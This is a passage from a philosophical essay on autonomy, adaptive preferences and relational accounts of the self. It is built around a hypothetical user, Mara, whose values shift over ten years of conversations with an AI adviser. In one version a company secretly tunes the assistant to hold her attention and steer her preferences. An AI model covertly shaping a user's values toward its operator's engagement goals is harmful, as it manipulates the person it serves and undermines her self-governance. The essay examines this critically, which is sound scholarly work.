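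Mara easily meets this condition when it comes to the quiet life, since she knows that her preference changed and has thought about why. She may not have noticed that her standards changed too, but she could become aware of that "in principle" if her friend pointed it out. She could then judge whether the new standards fit her practical identity, but after ten years that identity includes them. The condition is therefore much better at excluding a hidden slant than at excluding a slow change in the person judging.

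*Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez 2026), a reply to Aboodi's 2025 commentary, summarises his two objections. The first is that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but not in their own right. The second is that the concern with inauthenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures.

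Ordinary life offers some support for the first objection. People who change jobs or move to a new town pick up their neighbours' attitudes without noticing, and hardly anyone thinks something has gone wrong. If Aboodi is right, Mara has a complaint in version A, provided the secret tuning amounts to manipulation, but none in version B, where nobody intended the influence.

In their reply, subtitled *More than Manipulation*, Buijsman and colleagues hold that becoming alienated from one's identity is itself a problem, and that designers of AI systems need to take it into account. In 2025 they had linked their worry to manipulation and noted that philosophers define manipulation differently. Some require an intention to manipulate, while others think carelessness can be enough. If carelessness is enough, a company that let Mara's ratings steer her adviser for ten years without checking where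 they led may have manipulated her even in version B.

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025) independently supports looking beyond manipulation. Graff argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which is missing in many cases where algorithms select what people see. He instead asks whether people can act for genuine reasons and whether those reasons cohere with their commitments and plans. He thinks social media algorithms are likely to undermine both. Mara does better on both counts than the social media users he describes, because the assistant gave her real reasons and they fit the plans she now has.

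Aboodi's first objection is strongest as a claim about wrongdoing. Changing a person's values may wrong her only if it involves manipulation. But Buijsman and colleagues are right that a shift in values can be inauthentic without a manipulator, as in the case of the man with a childhood fear of dogs. They have a harder time showing that a shift is inauthentic merely because it went unnoticed, since a person who later notices it may be happy with it.

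### Is the worry only Western?

The cultural objection has some historical support, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that individual autonomy is a basic moral and political value as a modern development in the Western tradition. Buijsman and colleagues argued in 2025 that people outside WEIRD cultures are especially at risk, because language models mostly express WEIRD values and users may absorb them without noticing. If Aboodi is right, Buijsman and colleagues were defending those people by appealing to a value those people do not share.

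The claim about the models has fairly good support. *Which Humans?*, a 2023 study of how language models perform on psychological tasks, found that the models most resembled people from WEIRD societies, and resembled other populations less the more those populations differed from WEIRD ones (a correlation of −0.70). *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that the more recent models Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini also lean towards individualism in their advice, most strongly in dilemmas about gender and marriage, though they lean the other way on questions about authority at work. When users wrote in their native language, Claude's advice became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's advice changed only with the country that users named. Purposely Digital's *Weird* (2026), a blog post by Carter, gives the everyday example that ChatGPT, when asked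 to describe someone, tends to mention traits such as courage before roles such as mother or husband.

None of this requires users to care about autonomy in a Western sense. A woman's practical identity might consist largely of being a daughter and a sister. She might ask a chatbot about a marriage proposal and, after a year of such conversations, see her family's wishes as pressure. If she would be dismayed to learn how this happened, she has grown away from something she cared about, and her complaint is not individualist. Christman's 2009 test can account for this complaint because the life story she has to find acceptable may be mainly about her family. The test also does not require her to have formed her values independently of other people.

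This reply does not fully answer Aboodi's objection. Christman and Buijsman et al. both make the individual the judge of whether a new value fits her. She may think her parents or religious community should decide that, but these tests rely only on her own reflection. A chatbot's individualist advice could make this worse by teaching her to ask what she herself wants, apart from her family, which is the same question she would have to answer in these tests.

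## Preferences judged by their content and by the options the person had

A woman who must choose between a bad marriage and destitution may come to want the marriage. If she endorses it wholeheartedly and nobody has manipulated her, her preference would probably count as her own on most of the accounts discussed so far. Many people still think something is wrong with it. Philosophers who agree look at what she wants, or at what else she could have had. They call an account substantive if either of these can make a preference non-autonomous. Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts are procedural, because they consider only how a person forms her values or reflects on them.

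### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) used the fable against the form of utilitarianism that judges a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. He pointed out that such a utilitarian sees no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox that doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because it couldn't have them, so its indifference can hardly justify keeping them from it. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive.

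Elster separated adaptive preferences from similar phenomena. A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, and then going back to the country won't undo the change. If he has merely got used to the city, going back probably will undo it. Elster did not think this test conclusive, because addiction can also be irreversible. Wishful thinking changes beliefs rather than preferences. A man who misses a promotion may come to believe that his superiors fear his ability. If he instead decides that the top job was never worth having, he has changed what he values, and his new preference is adaptive.

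Adaptive preferences can form without a manipulator. A tyrant benefits when his subjects want little, but Elster thought this benefit did not explain why they want little. In his view, they stop wanting what they cannot have because wanting it is painful.

People can also get this relief on purpose. Someone who sees that she is frustrated, and why, may set out to want less, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Elster called this character planning and had no objection to it. He objected to adaptation because it happens "behind my back", driven by something more like an urge than a decision. Adaptation also tends to leave people meeker than their situation requires. It usually works by belittling what is out of reach, while a planner tries to see the good in what she has. Elster thought that in most cases an observer could tell the two apart only by finding out how the want had formed.

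According to Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, character planning also differs from sour grapes in its result, because it leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox may still like ripe, sweet grapes as much as ever and yet scorn these grapes, which are ripe and sweet.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Elster admitted that he could not define an autonomous want. He could list ways in which wants fail to be autonomous, but he would not claim that all other wants were autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster therefore cannot explain what is wrong with the fox's adaptation, or why deliberately planning one's preferences is better. The fault can't be that adaptation is a causal process, because planning has causes too, or that it is unconscious, because few people consciously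 decide to want food or sleep. Appealing to the higher-order desires that guide a planner doesn't help either, because these can also be adaptive. The woman in Friedman's example, brought up to be subordinate, may approve of obedience only because her society offers so little to independent women.

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Covert influence undermines the decision-making. An influence is covert, in his sense, if it could explain a person's commitment only while hidden from her. In an example he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. A customer who learns about the frames may find his own reasons for wanting ice cream, or he may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, he cannot sincerely go on wanting it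 simply because of the frames. Similarly, the fox cannot go on thinking the grapes are sour once he admits that he thinks so only because they are out of reach, whereas a planner can shape her preferences knowing exactly what she is doing.

Colburn's account doesn't judge the content of a preference, so it is close to the historical accounts. It gives a definite test, which Hyun's definition lacks. In version A, the test is whether the assistant's influence would have worked if Mara had known about the company's tuning. Suppose the assistant had told her each evening that it speaks well of rest because people who stay at home talk to it more. If knowing this would have stopped the influence from working, the influence was covert. If she would have found the case for rest just as good, the company's secret doesn't explain her preference. The same test applies to the drift in version B.

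The test also has an odd result. If Mara learns about the tuning at 35, thinks the case over and still finds it good, then her own reasons explain her preference from that day on, and the influence is no longer covert. But she finds those reasons good partly because of standards she learned from the assistant.

Others doubt that covert influence matters at all. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Ice cream that someone covertly came to want may still be delicious. Colburn can respond that the question is who decided, which a good result doesn't answer. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), he makes the stronger claim that satisfying a preference contributes to a person's life going well if and only if the preference is authentic, and that a preference is authentic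 if and only if it has no covert explanation. It would follow that satisfying a covertly formed preference for ice cream contributes nothing to a person's life going well, though she may still enjoy the taste. This is hard to believe of harmless pleasures but more plausible of a whole way of life.

### Flourishing as the standard

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges adaptive preferences by their content. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less pay than the men and did not think this wrong, because that was how things were. Other women, in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, were malnourished and lacked reliable clean water, but showed no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their condition as unjust. Nussbaum concluded that a government cannot judge how well such people are doing just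 by asking whether they are satisfied. She proposed a list of ten central capabilities that everyone should have, including health, bodily safety, practical reason, play and the company of others.

Nussbaum's list concerns what people are able to do, whether or not they choose to do it. She does not object if someone with plenty of food fasts. So on this view Mara's quiet evenings are not a failing, provided she could still spend them differently if she wanted to.

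Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences more narrowly in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that do not favour flourishing, and if she would probably give it up under better conditions and after thinking about what is worth having. By this definition, Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay may be inappropriately adaptive, but a monk's preference for poverty is not if he chose it while living comfortably and would choose it again.

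Khader also denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. A mother who eats last may know what she is giving up, and may be making a shrewd bargain for her children's future or for her own safety in a household where she has little power. Khader thinks her adviser has a reason to help her get better choices, but not to treat her as unable to choose.

So these theories mainly address whether a preference is good for a person. If Mara's life with the assistant has left her without human company, it may well fall short of basic flourishing. Her friend could be right to say so, but the preference might still be Mara's own. Concluding that a preference isn't a person's own because it is bad for them requires a further argument, and Susan Wolf comes closest to supplying one.

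### JoJo and the ability to see what is good

Wolf's 1987 essay *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* describes JoJo, the favourite son of a cruel dictator, Jo the First. As a boy, JoJo spends his days with his father and admires him, and he grows up to act the same way, sending people to prison or to torture on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and he approves of the sort of man he is when he reflects on it. His desires, values and plans are consistent with one another.

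Frankfurt's account gives no reason to think that JoJo fails to govern himself. Wolf thinks JoJo is not responsible for his cruelty, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. On her view, responsible people must act from values they endorse, and must also be able to recognise what is true and good and act accordingly. Wolf developed this idea into the Reason View in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990).

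The requirement concerns an ability, so a person can be badly mistaken and still meet it. Someone who spends his savings foolishly could have seen that this was foolish, but JoJo probably could not have seen the cruelty.

Wolf's view also bears on the puzzle about children. On Noggle's solution, a child's first values are her own whether her parents, a tyrant or an AI supplied them. Wolf can distinguish these cases by how the upbringing affected the child's ability to recognize bad values. Good parents choose their daughter's first values, just as Jo the First chose his son's, but they leave her able to notice when they were wrong. An AI would pass the same test if it left a child able to do this and fail otherwise, even if nobody at the company meant any harm.

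This account is hard to use for deciding whether a person's values are their own. JoJo's cruelty seems entirely his own, since he is not alienated from it and has no gentler self beneath it. Wolf was writing about responsibility, and a person may not be responsible for values that are nonetheless his. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, accepts that the same is true of autonomy. He defines autonomy mainly as the capacity to discern and pursue what genuinely matters, and makes authenticity secondary. On that view, whether Mara could still recognise what is good about music matters more than whether the quiet life is her own.

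Mara probably could, at least in the original story. The assistant told her truths and taught her to weigh reasons, roughly the opposite of JoJo's education. But someone who weighs reasons well may still lack the ability Wolf has in mind. A person can become very good at finding the vanity in an ambition and lose the ability to hear beauty in music. The cello Mara hears through the wall may be evidence that she hasn't lost that ability.

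### Can an open option be closed to the imagination?

Elster thought that if a person wants to do something, is free not to do it and knows that she is free, then necessity did not produce her want, so it is not an adaptive preference. He added that other disreputable mechanisms may have produced it.

By this test, Mara's preference is not adaptive in any of the four versions, because the music schools were open to her and she knew it. Her age complicates this a little, since at 35 and out of practice, she may find that some careers have closed to her. If she now tells herself that they were never worth having, part of her contentment could be sour grapes, but that would have come after her preference changed, so it cannot explain the change.

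An assistant can affect Mara's options without removing any of them. If all its stories were about poor and bitter musicians, she would still know that she could take up music, but when she tried to picture it she would see a tired woman in a cheap hotel. Elster already required that a person know she is free, because an option she has never heard of is no evidence that her want is independent of necessity. It would be a small extension to require that she also be able to imagine the option reasonably well.

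But not every loss of appeal can count as a restriction, for the same reason that not every selection of truths can count as bypassing. A narrower rule would count an option as restricted only if the person could no longer describe it in a way that someone who had chosen it would recognise. Mara's friend might ask her what a good day in a musician's life is like. If she could describe the rehearsal where the slow movement finally comes together, the train home and the argument about tempo, and still said she preferred her evenings, the option would not be restricted. If she could describe only bitterness and unpaid rent, it would be, even if every story she had heard was true.

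Even then, Mara's preference might have caused the loss. People who give up a sport soon stop picturing themselves playing it, but that isn't why they gave it up. The narrowing of her imagination counts against the assistant only if it came first and helped to change her preference. A record of the conversations could show this much better than Mara's memory could. Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities gives a separate reason to care about the narrowing, whichever came first, because it includes being able to imagine and think.

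### Do these accounts insult people who adapt sensibly?

La Fontaine ends his version of the fable by asking whether the fox, in calling the grapes he couldn't reach unripe, didn't do better than to complain. Elster printed the verse at the head of *Sour grapes*, the title chapter of his 1983 book, and La Fontaine's question is a good objection to him. Everybody adjusts to what is possible. People come to love the food of the place where they grew up and the work they could get, and a woman too short to be a professional dancer may become a devoted choreographer. Bruckner argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. On his view, the test should be the person's own appraisal, and if she endorses a preference on reflection, others should presume that it is a good guide for her.

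The objection is especially strong in the case of disabled people, who often rate their lives much higher than outsiders expect. Some bioethicists attribute this to adaptation. But Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preferences, based on autonomy and on well-being, supports a blanket claim that disabled people's judgements of their own lives are distorted.

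Bruckner is surely right that adapting is often sensible. His test is less helpful in Mara's case because it relies on her own reflection, which the assistant helped to form. Khader's definition also avoids the insult, by exempting everyone whose preference is compatible with basic flourishing and not treating the rest as confused.

The appraisal is harder still when a person's values change over time. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person as judged from one time in her life and good for her as judged from another, because some experiences transform what she cares about. From Mara's standpoint at 25, the quiet life may have been a serious loss. At 35, it may be very good for her, and taking it away would hurt her without benefiting her younger self.

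### Does adaptation explain anything?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. The examples above make his claim plausible. The choreographer's preference is adaptive and unobjectionable. Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay would be just as troubling if she had picked it up from a book while better jobs were available to her. Injustice, or harm to her, seems to explain the trouble in either case.

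*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some, but not all, adaptive preferences involve a peculiar mistake in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. The fox might at first use "sour" to describe a taste and later use it to mean little more than "up there". Mara could make the same kind of mistake if she came to call any pleasure in playing for other people "a wish for applause". Someone could find this mistake without having a theory of the good life.

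But the fault would be the same if she had slipped into it for some other reason, so Dorsey's main point still holds. Adaptation is still a useful warning sign, because someone who rejects exactly what she couldn't have might want it if she could have it. The warning does not apply to Mara, who could have had music, unless a narrowed imagination counts as a restriction.

### Who chooses the standard?

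A standard outside the person is attractive here because the assistant cannot have changed it by changing her. But someone has to decide what that standard is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the complaint that if people who freely choose to live under another's authority count as non-autonomous for that reason, then only people whose way of life the theorist finds acceptable are autonomous. Accounts that treat dependence and domination as undermining autonomy face the same complaint. One reply is to include in the standard only a few values, which reasonable people who otherwise disagree could all accept. Knutzen also argues that views like his, properly understood, need not conflict with liberal politics.

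Wolf's standard is what is actually true and good, so in a sense nobody chooses it. But the people who apply it can rely only on their own opinions about what is true and good. Jo the First, for example, would have been confident that his son could tell good from bad.

A company whose AI influences people's preferences may also choose the standard for judging those preferences. Suppose the company in version A responds to criticism by dropping its target for hours of conversation and training the assistant to raise its users' flourishing instead. The company's staff define the measure of flourishing, giving a lot of weight to low stress and very little to achievement. The assistant then steers Mara towards the same quiet evenings, and by the company's measure it has done her good.

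Nussbaum and Khader can object that no company should set the measure alone. Nussbaum offers her list as open to revision and as something that people of different religions and philosophies could endorse. Khader wants outsiders to work out what flourishing requires together with the people whose lives are in question. This would protect Mara from one company's idea of a good life, but less so if most of those people also formed their ideas of a good life in conversation with assistants, particularly if the assistants lean the same way.

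## Autonomy as dependent on relationships and social standing

Mara's friend could look at who has power over her life, how she would manage without the assistant, and whether she still explains herself to anyone else, instead of arguing about what she wants and whether it is good for her. Philosophers who hold relational accounts, many of them feminists, think autonomy depends partly on facts like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes their objection to the ideal of the "self-made man", which treats people as cut off from their relationships and makes self-sufficiency the goal. So depending on something can't by itself count against Mara's autonomy, since everyone depends on something.

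Some relational accounts claim only that relationships help to cause autonomy. Hardly anyone denies that children learn to reason and to trust their feelings from the people around them. On this view, autonomy could outlast the relationships that produced it, as a singer keeps her voice after her teacher dies. Other accounts claim that relationships are part of what autonomy is, as having a spouse is part of being a wife. Two people with the same mind could then differ in autonomy because they stand in different relationships. In *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, Holroyd formulates the stronger claim as the view that standing in certain social relations is a necessary condition for autonomous agency.

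The stronger claim, that relationships are part of autonomy itself, matters more for Mara. If it is true, her friend can judge her autonomy partly by looking at her relationships, without relying on her opinion. If relationships only cause autonomy, their effects lie in her abilities and attitudes, which the assistant helped to form. Baumann (2008) warns that the distinction between causes and parts of autonomy compares people at a single moment and needs rethinking once autonomy extends over time. Over ten years the distinction does blur, because a friend who argues with Mara every month both helped to make her independent and is part of what keeps her so.

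### Who has power over Mara?

Marina Oshana defends the stronger claim in her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). She holds that autonomous people have the ability to oversee the decisions, activities and personal ties central to their lives, the authority to do so, and the power to act on that ability. This requires that nobody dominate them, whatever they prefer. Her examples of people who lack autonomy include voluntary slaves and members of restrictive religious orders, some of whom approve of their position. She also discusses Shakila, a girl subjected to the Afghan custom of baad, in which a family hands over a girl to settle a dispute. Oshana argues that it would have made no practical difference if Shakila had been older and had agreed.

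The company that runs Mara's assistant can hold power over her in Oshana's sense. It is doubtful that the software itself can, and it cannot lock her door or spend her savings. The company can change the assistant's manner overnight, raise the price or close the service, and Mara would have no say in losing her evening companionship. Unlike an electricity supplier, on which people also depend, the company could use its service to change a customer's mind about moving house.

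The company has this power in versions A and B, but used it to hold Mara's attention only in A. Oshana's condition, however, concerns whether others control Mara's life, and they may be able to do that without having tried. On Oshana's account, B may therefore be nearly as worrying as A, although nobody in B manipulated anyone. Mara's request in version C doesn't help much, since the company has the same power whether or not she asked for its effects. In version D, the degree of control depends on the mentor. A mentor who pays Mara's rent and sulks when she sees her friends has more control over her than any assistant does, while one she meets for coffee has very little.

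The company's power over Mara also depends on how easily she could leave. With savings, friends and some musical skill left, she could cancel her subscription and miss it for a month. If she has lost touch with everyone, the same subscription gives the company much more power over her. Her friend can find out most of this from her diary and bank statements. Judges look for similar facts when a will leaves everything to a carer.

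### Trusting one's own judgement

Paul Benson thinks a person can lose her freedom without anyone controlling her if she stops regarding herself as competent to act. Allen (2008), in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, retells the case Benson used in 1994. In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband tricks his wife into thinking she is losing her mind so that she won't notice he is after something valuable in their house. In Benson's version, the husband is a respected Victorian psychologist who sincerely attributes his wife's distress to defective reasoning, as the medicine of his day taught. She loses confidence in her decisions, feels unworthy to act in front of others and avoids company. She can still reason, and nobody set out to deceive her. Benson concluded that freedom requires a sense of being worthy to act, including trust in one's ability to explain oneself to others.

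Allen replies that Christman's early theory can handle the case. The wife would reject the way her motives formed if she learned that her husband had misdiagnosed her. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a wrong forecast is still free, but the misdiagnosis damages the wife's ability to evaluate herself, which she needs to deliberate at all. Allen also denies that she must be able to explain herself to others. In his example, Friedrich believes he is a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit, convinced that nobody could understand why. Allen counts him as free if he can still measure his conduct against his own ideals.

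Allen is probably right about Friedrich, but his other examples fit AI advisers well. Flattery can make a person so dependent on praise that she can no longer judge herself critically. Someone can do similar damage with the truth by repeatedly pointing out faults she admits to and implying that she can't fix them. Mara's assistant may have left her unable to trust any wish to be heard, even if it was right every time it found a wish for applause in her plans.

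Mara's friend could learn a lot by watching her during a week when the service was down. Mara might choose a concert, answer a difficult letter and decide whether she liked the concert, or she might put these things off until the assistant was back. Using an adviser for tax or medicine shows no lack of self-trust, since the adviser knows more. But Mara would have reason to worry if she waited for the assistant's opinion on whether she had enjoyed herself. She may do very well in such a week, though, because ten years of practice in weighing reasons could have made her more confident.

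### Does anyone still ask her for reasons?

Andrea Westlund thinks that an autonomous person holds herself answerable for her commitments. As Westlund explains in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (Westlund 2011), such a person takes other people's legitimate questions as addressed to her, feels that she owes a response, and is open to finding that she has no good one. She need not be able to defend her commitments successfully. Someone whose deference is "deep" instead hears every challenge as addressed through her to somebody else. A wife who proudly puts her husband's wishes first can still be autonomous if she will answer for doing so, but not if her only thought is that the question is one for him.

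Christman suggests that holding oneself answerable is just an ability to sift reasons. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential person may construct arguments well but not expect herself to answer for anything. The difference matters for people who learn to argue from an AI, because they could become very good at arguing and still refer every hard question back to the assistant.

Mara did not, since she spent her weekend away working out an answer herself. If she had pasted her friend's message into the assistant and forwarded its reply, he would have had reason to worry, although people also ask friends to help them word a letter. The important question is whether she would stand behind the reply when he pressed her on it. He could also question her standards by asking why a wish for applause should count so heavily against a life in music. If she treats that as an open question, she is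 answerable for the standard as well as the preference. But an assistant could also have taught her to be too sure of herself, and Westlund thinks excessive confidence can undermine autonomy as surely as severe self-doubt.

Suppose the friend gives up and nobody else asks. Westlund accepts that a person can be answerable without being challenged. Most people hold some values that nobody has ever questioned, and Westlund does not think those values are less autonomous as a result. So Mara does not lose her autonomy merely because her other relationships have faded. But it becomes much harder to know whether she is still willing to answer for herself, and that willingness may weaken if she never uses it.

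The assistant could ask Mara for reasons too, and perhaps does so more often than her friends. But Catriona Mackenzie, in her chapter of the collection edited by Veltman and Piper, points out that accountability is mutual, in that a person who answers to others also regards herself as entitled to demand answers from them. In version D, Mara can ask her mentor why he told her so many stories about unhappy musicians, and he has to justify himself or look evasive. In version A, the assistant can produce an explanation, but the people who tuned it take no part in the conversation. In version B, there is no one she could ask. This gives someone who is troubled by B but not by D a reason for the difference that doesn't depend on the words Mara heard.

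*Answerability*, a chapter that defends the stronger relational claim against Westlund, argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. Had Shakila been older, she might have been able to explain and defend her consent, but she would still have had no control over her life.

### Three dimensions of autonomy

Mackenzie thinks philosophers misunderstand each other on such cases because they treat autonomy as one thing. She distinguishes three dimensions of autonomy, each of which a person can have in degrees.

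| Dimension | What it requires | Mara at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Freedom, and real opportunities to choose what to value, who to be and what to do | She is free, but some musical careers have probably closed to her |
| Self-governance | Competence and authenticity | She reasons better than she did at 25; whether the quiet life is authentic is still in dispute |
| Self-authorisation | Regarding herself as entitled to run her life and accountable for it, with self-respect and self-trust, and having others treat her that way | She worked out her own reply to her friend; how far she trusts herself without the assistant is uncertain |

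The dimensions affect one another. Poor opportunities can shape what a person thinks she is capable of, and contempt from others can wear away the confidence she needs to make decisions. Mackenzie also thinks that people come to know themselves, and form their reasons and values, largely through conversation. It therefore matters a great deal who they talk to. If Mara talks mainly to one assistant, she works out who she is mainly with that assistant, and a company can change it without asking her.

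Mackenzie largely adopts Christman's 2009 test for authenticity, so her theory has the same problem, which is that Mara's reflection is part of what changed. Westlund came to think that authenticity has more to do with an integrated identity than with autonomy, and that a person can have either authenticity or autonomy without the other. So if the friend found that the company dominates Mara, he would learn something important about her life, but not that her love of quiet evenings was implanted.

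### Signs of dependence that others can see

*Situating Vulnerability*, by Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), applies relational ideas to AI systems that remember users and speak to them in a caring voice. It draws on philosophical work, some of it Mackenzie's, that treats vulnerability as arising between people and their circumstances. Xu and colleagues argue that the harm usually builds up over many replies, for example when constant validation teaches a user to take disagreement as a lack of care. Rules that restrict caring language for everyone would not address this gradual harm, and would also take away support that has helped isolated people.

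Two of the five kinds of vulnerable situation that Xu and colleagues describe fit Mara. In one, a person comes to leave decisions to the system, or the system shapes them without her noticing. The signs include handing over consequential choices and repeatedly seeking confirmation. In the other, her relationship with the system becomes her main outlet and displaces human ties. The signs include declarations of exclusive intimacy and distress when the system is unavailable. Xu and colleagues would not limit protection to listed groups such as minors and the elderly, because anyone can become vulnerable after a divorce or a lost job. They offer the scheme as a guide for designers and regulators, not as a diagnosis, so the signs are reasons to look more closely.

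An outsider can notice such signs without asking Mara whether she is happy with her life, so her contentment, which the assistant helped to produce, can't hide them. This is the main advantage of relational accounts over endorsement accounts. Benson's and Westlund's conditions do concern her state of mind, but her conduct is evidence of it that doesn't depend on her opinion of the quiet life. The outsider must still judge when a preference for solitude has become isolation.

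### Monks, devoted partners and other people who choose dependence

On Oshana's view, people under another's control are not autonomous, however they came to accept that control. This applies to a monk who vows to obey an abbot, who decides where he lives and what work he does, and to a woman who follows her husband from city to city for his career and lets him choose the cities. Yet if both knew what they were doing, it seems arrogant to say that they do not govern themselves. Someone who deliberately took an AI adviser as a guide in life would be in the same position.

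Oshana accepts much of this. She agrees that her theory is in a sense perfectionist, in that it treats some ways of living as better whatever the people living them think. But she holds that the commitment to autonomy can give way to other values, so the monk's life may be excellent and meaningful without being autonomous. This position is consistent, but it is unlikely to satisfy a monk who thinks his vow was his most autonomous act.

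Mackenzie considers Oshana's view too strong, because even people under severe oppression make plans and have commitments that are their own. On her account, the monk has given up some self-determination but kept much of the other two dimensions. She adds that religious commitment is compatible with accountability unless the commitment is dogmatic.

*Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* defends chosen dependence differently, arguing that a person's authority over her own choices must be something she can share, so sharing it by a promise or a vow is a way of using it. But she can share it only if others already recognise her as having equal authority. In version C, Mara's request to be changed could be an exercise of her own authority, but it is a poor one if the assistant treats any later wish to stop as a mood to talk her out of. An abbot may argue with a monk who announces that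 he is leaving, but he should not treat the announcement as a symptom.

Holroyd raises a more practical difficulty. Autonomy is supposed to protect people from paternalism, but if it consists partly in a person's relationships, a woman with a domineering husband could lose that protection because of how he behaves, even though her own mind is sound. Holroyd concludes that an account which makes relationships a necessary part of autonomy cannot settle who should be protected from paternalism. Mackenzie replies that when others fail to treat someone as an equal, the right response is to reform the institutions at fault and support that person, not to interfere with her choices. In Mara's case, this would mean regulating the company and not interfering with how she spends her evenings.

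Mackenzie's reply is a good one, but it depends on her view that everyone deserves respect as a person, however autonomous they are. This means that respect rather than autonomy protects Mara from interference, and Holroyd wants autonomy to keep that role. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, addresses both the charge of paternalism and another common complaint, that these views make many people much less autonomous than anyone had thought. This second complaint becomes more pressing as AI advisers spread, though treating autonomy as a matter of degree makes the conclusion less shocking.

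Even a friend who has no wish to interfere may disagree with Mara about her autonomy. Lee (2022) argues that Westlund's account helps with such disagreements because it makes autonomy a matter of being open to other people's questions. On this account, the friend would have to raise his doubts with Mara and listen to her answers before reaching a conclusion. She could fairly ask him what he would accept as evidence that he was wrong.

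## Values as part of a life story, and AI as co-author

If the friend asks Mara how she came to want a quiet life, she will probably answer with a story. She was ambitious and unhappy, she learned to ask what the ambition was for, and she found that she preferred her evenings at home. Philosophers who hold narrative accounts think that telling this story and living by it help to make her who she is, and that a value is hers if it has a place in the story.

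### A self-told story and its two limits

Marya Schechtman gave this view its best-known form in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). She was more interested in which actions, traits and values are truly someone's than in what makes someone the same person she was years ago, the question most philosophers of personal identity had asked. She argued that a person creates her identity by forming a story of her life and living it out, and that a trait is hers to the degree that it fits the story. The story usually guides people without being spelled out, as when a woman refuses a second drink because she thinks of herself as an alcoholic's daughter.

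Schechtman set two limits on these stories. The articulation constraint requires that a person be able to explain, when asked, why she acts and feels as she does. If a man is cold to his brother and has no idea why, the coldness is less fully his than his love of sailing, which he can explain. The reality constraint requires that the story fit the facts. A man who believes he commanded the French army at Waterloo is not Napoleon, even if he lives as though he were.

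Some critics think these constraints exclude too many people. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, argues that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident, overlooks the work of interpreting it, and so excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood. Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera (2010) also find the constraints too restrictive. Mara's case poses the opposite problem, because she satisfies both constraints easily. The assistant told her only truths, and ten years of practice in weighing reasons have made her unusually good at explaining herself.

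In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), David DeGrazia used Schechtman's view to explain how someone can change deeply and still be true to herself. He argued that such a change is authentic if it belongs to a project of self-creation that the person owns, meaning that she pursues it autonomously and is honest about it. He denied that people have a fixed inner self that they betray by changing. A shy man who joins a theatre group to become bolder is still being himself, because becoming bolder is part of the life he is making. DeGrazia applied this view to people who take antidepressants to alter their personalities.

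Version C, in which Mara asked for the change, fits this description well. In versions A and B, her only project at 25 was music. But many good changes begin without a prior project, as when a man inherits a garden and grows to love it, so DeGrazia's condition works better as a sign that a change is authentic than as a requirement for every value. People can also easily invent a project afterwards. At 35, Mara may say she was "always looking for a way out of performing", and the assistant can find three remarks from her twenties that support this. A diary entry from the time saying where she hoped to be in ten years would be better evidence.

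### Other people write part of everyone's story

Nobody composes a life story alone. Parents tell a child what she was like before she can remember, and a man's sister may know better than he does why he left the law. In *Holding and Letting Go* (2014), the philosopher Hilde Lindemann says we "hold" people in their identities when we treat them according to the stories we use to make sense of who they are. Holding helps people flourish when it is done well, but when done badly it damages their self-respect and limits their part in social life. The stories have to change as the person changes, and families often fail at this, for example by treating a confident woman of forty as the timid child she used to be.

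So the fact that the assistant helped write Mara's story is not an objection by itself. Lindemann's idea also applies to the friend, who still holds Mara in her identity as a musician. He may be preserving a part of her that she has lost sight of, or refusing to let go of a person she no longer is. He can't tell which from his memories of her, because they are all of her as a musician.

### When an assistant keeps the record

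In her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor describes tools that record a working week or a family holiday, summarise the highlights and prepare a diary. Researchers have built more intimate versions. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews 13 systems (28.9 per cent of its sample) that help people keep a journal. Another system in the review uses reflective dialogue to help people form finer concepts for their emotions, and so gives them some of the words they will later use to explain themselves.

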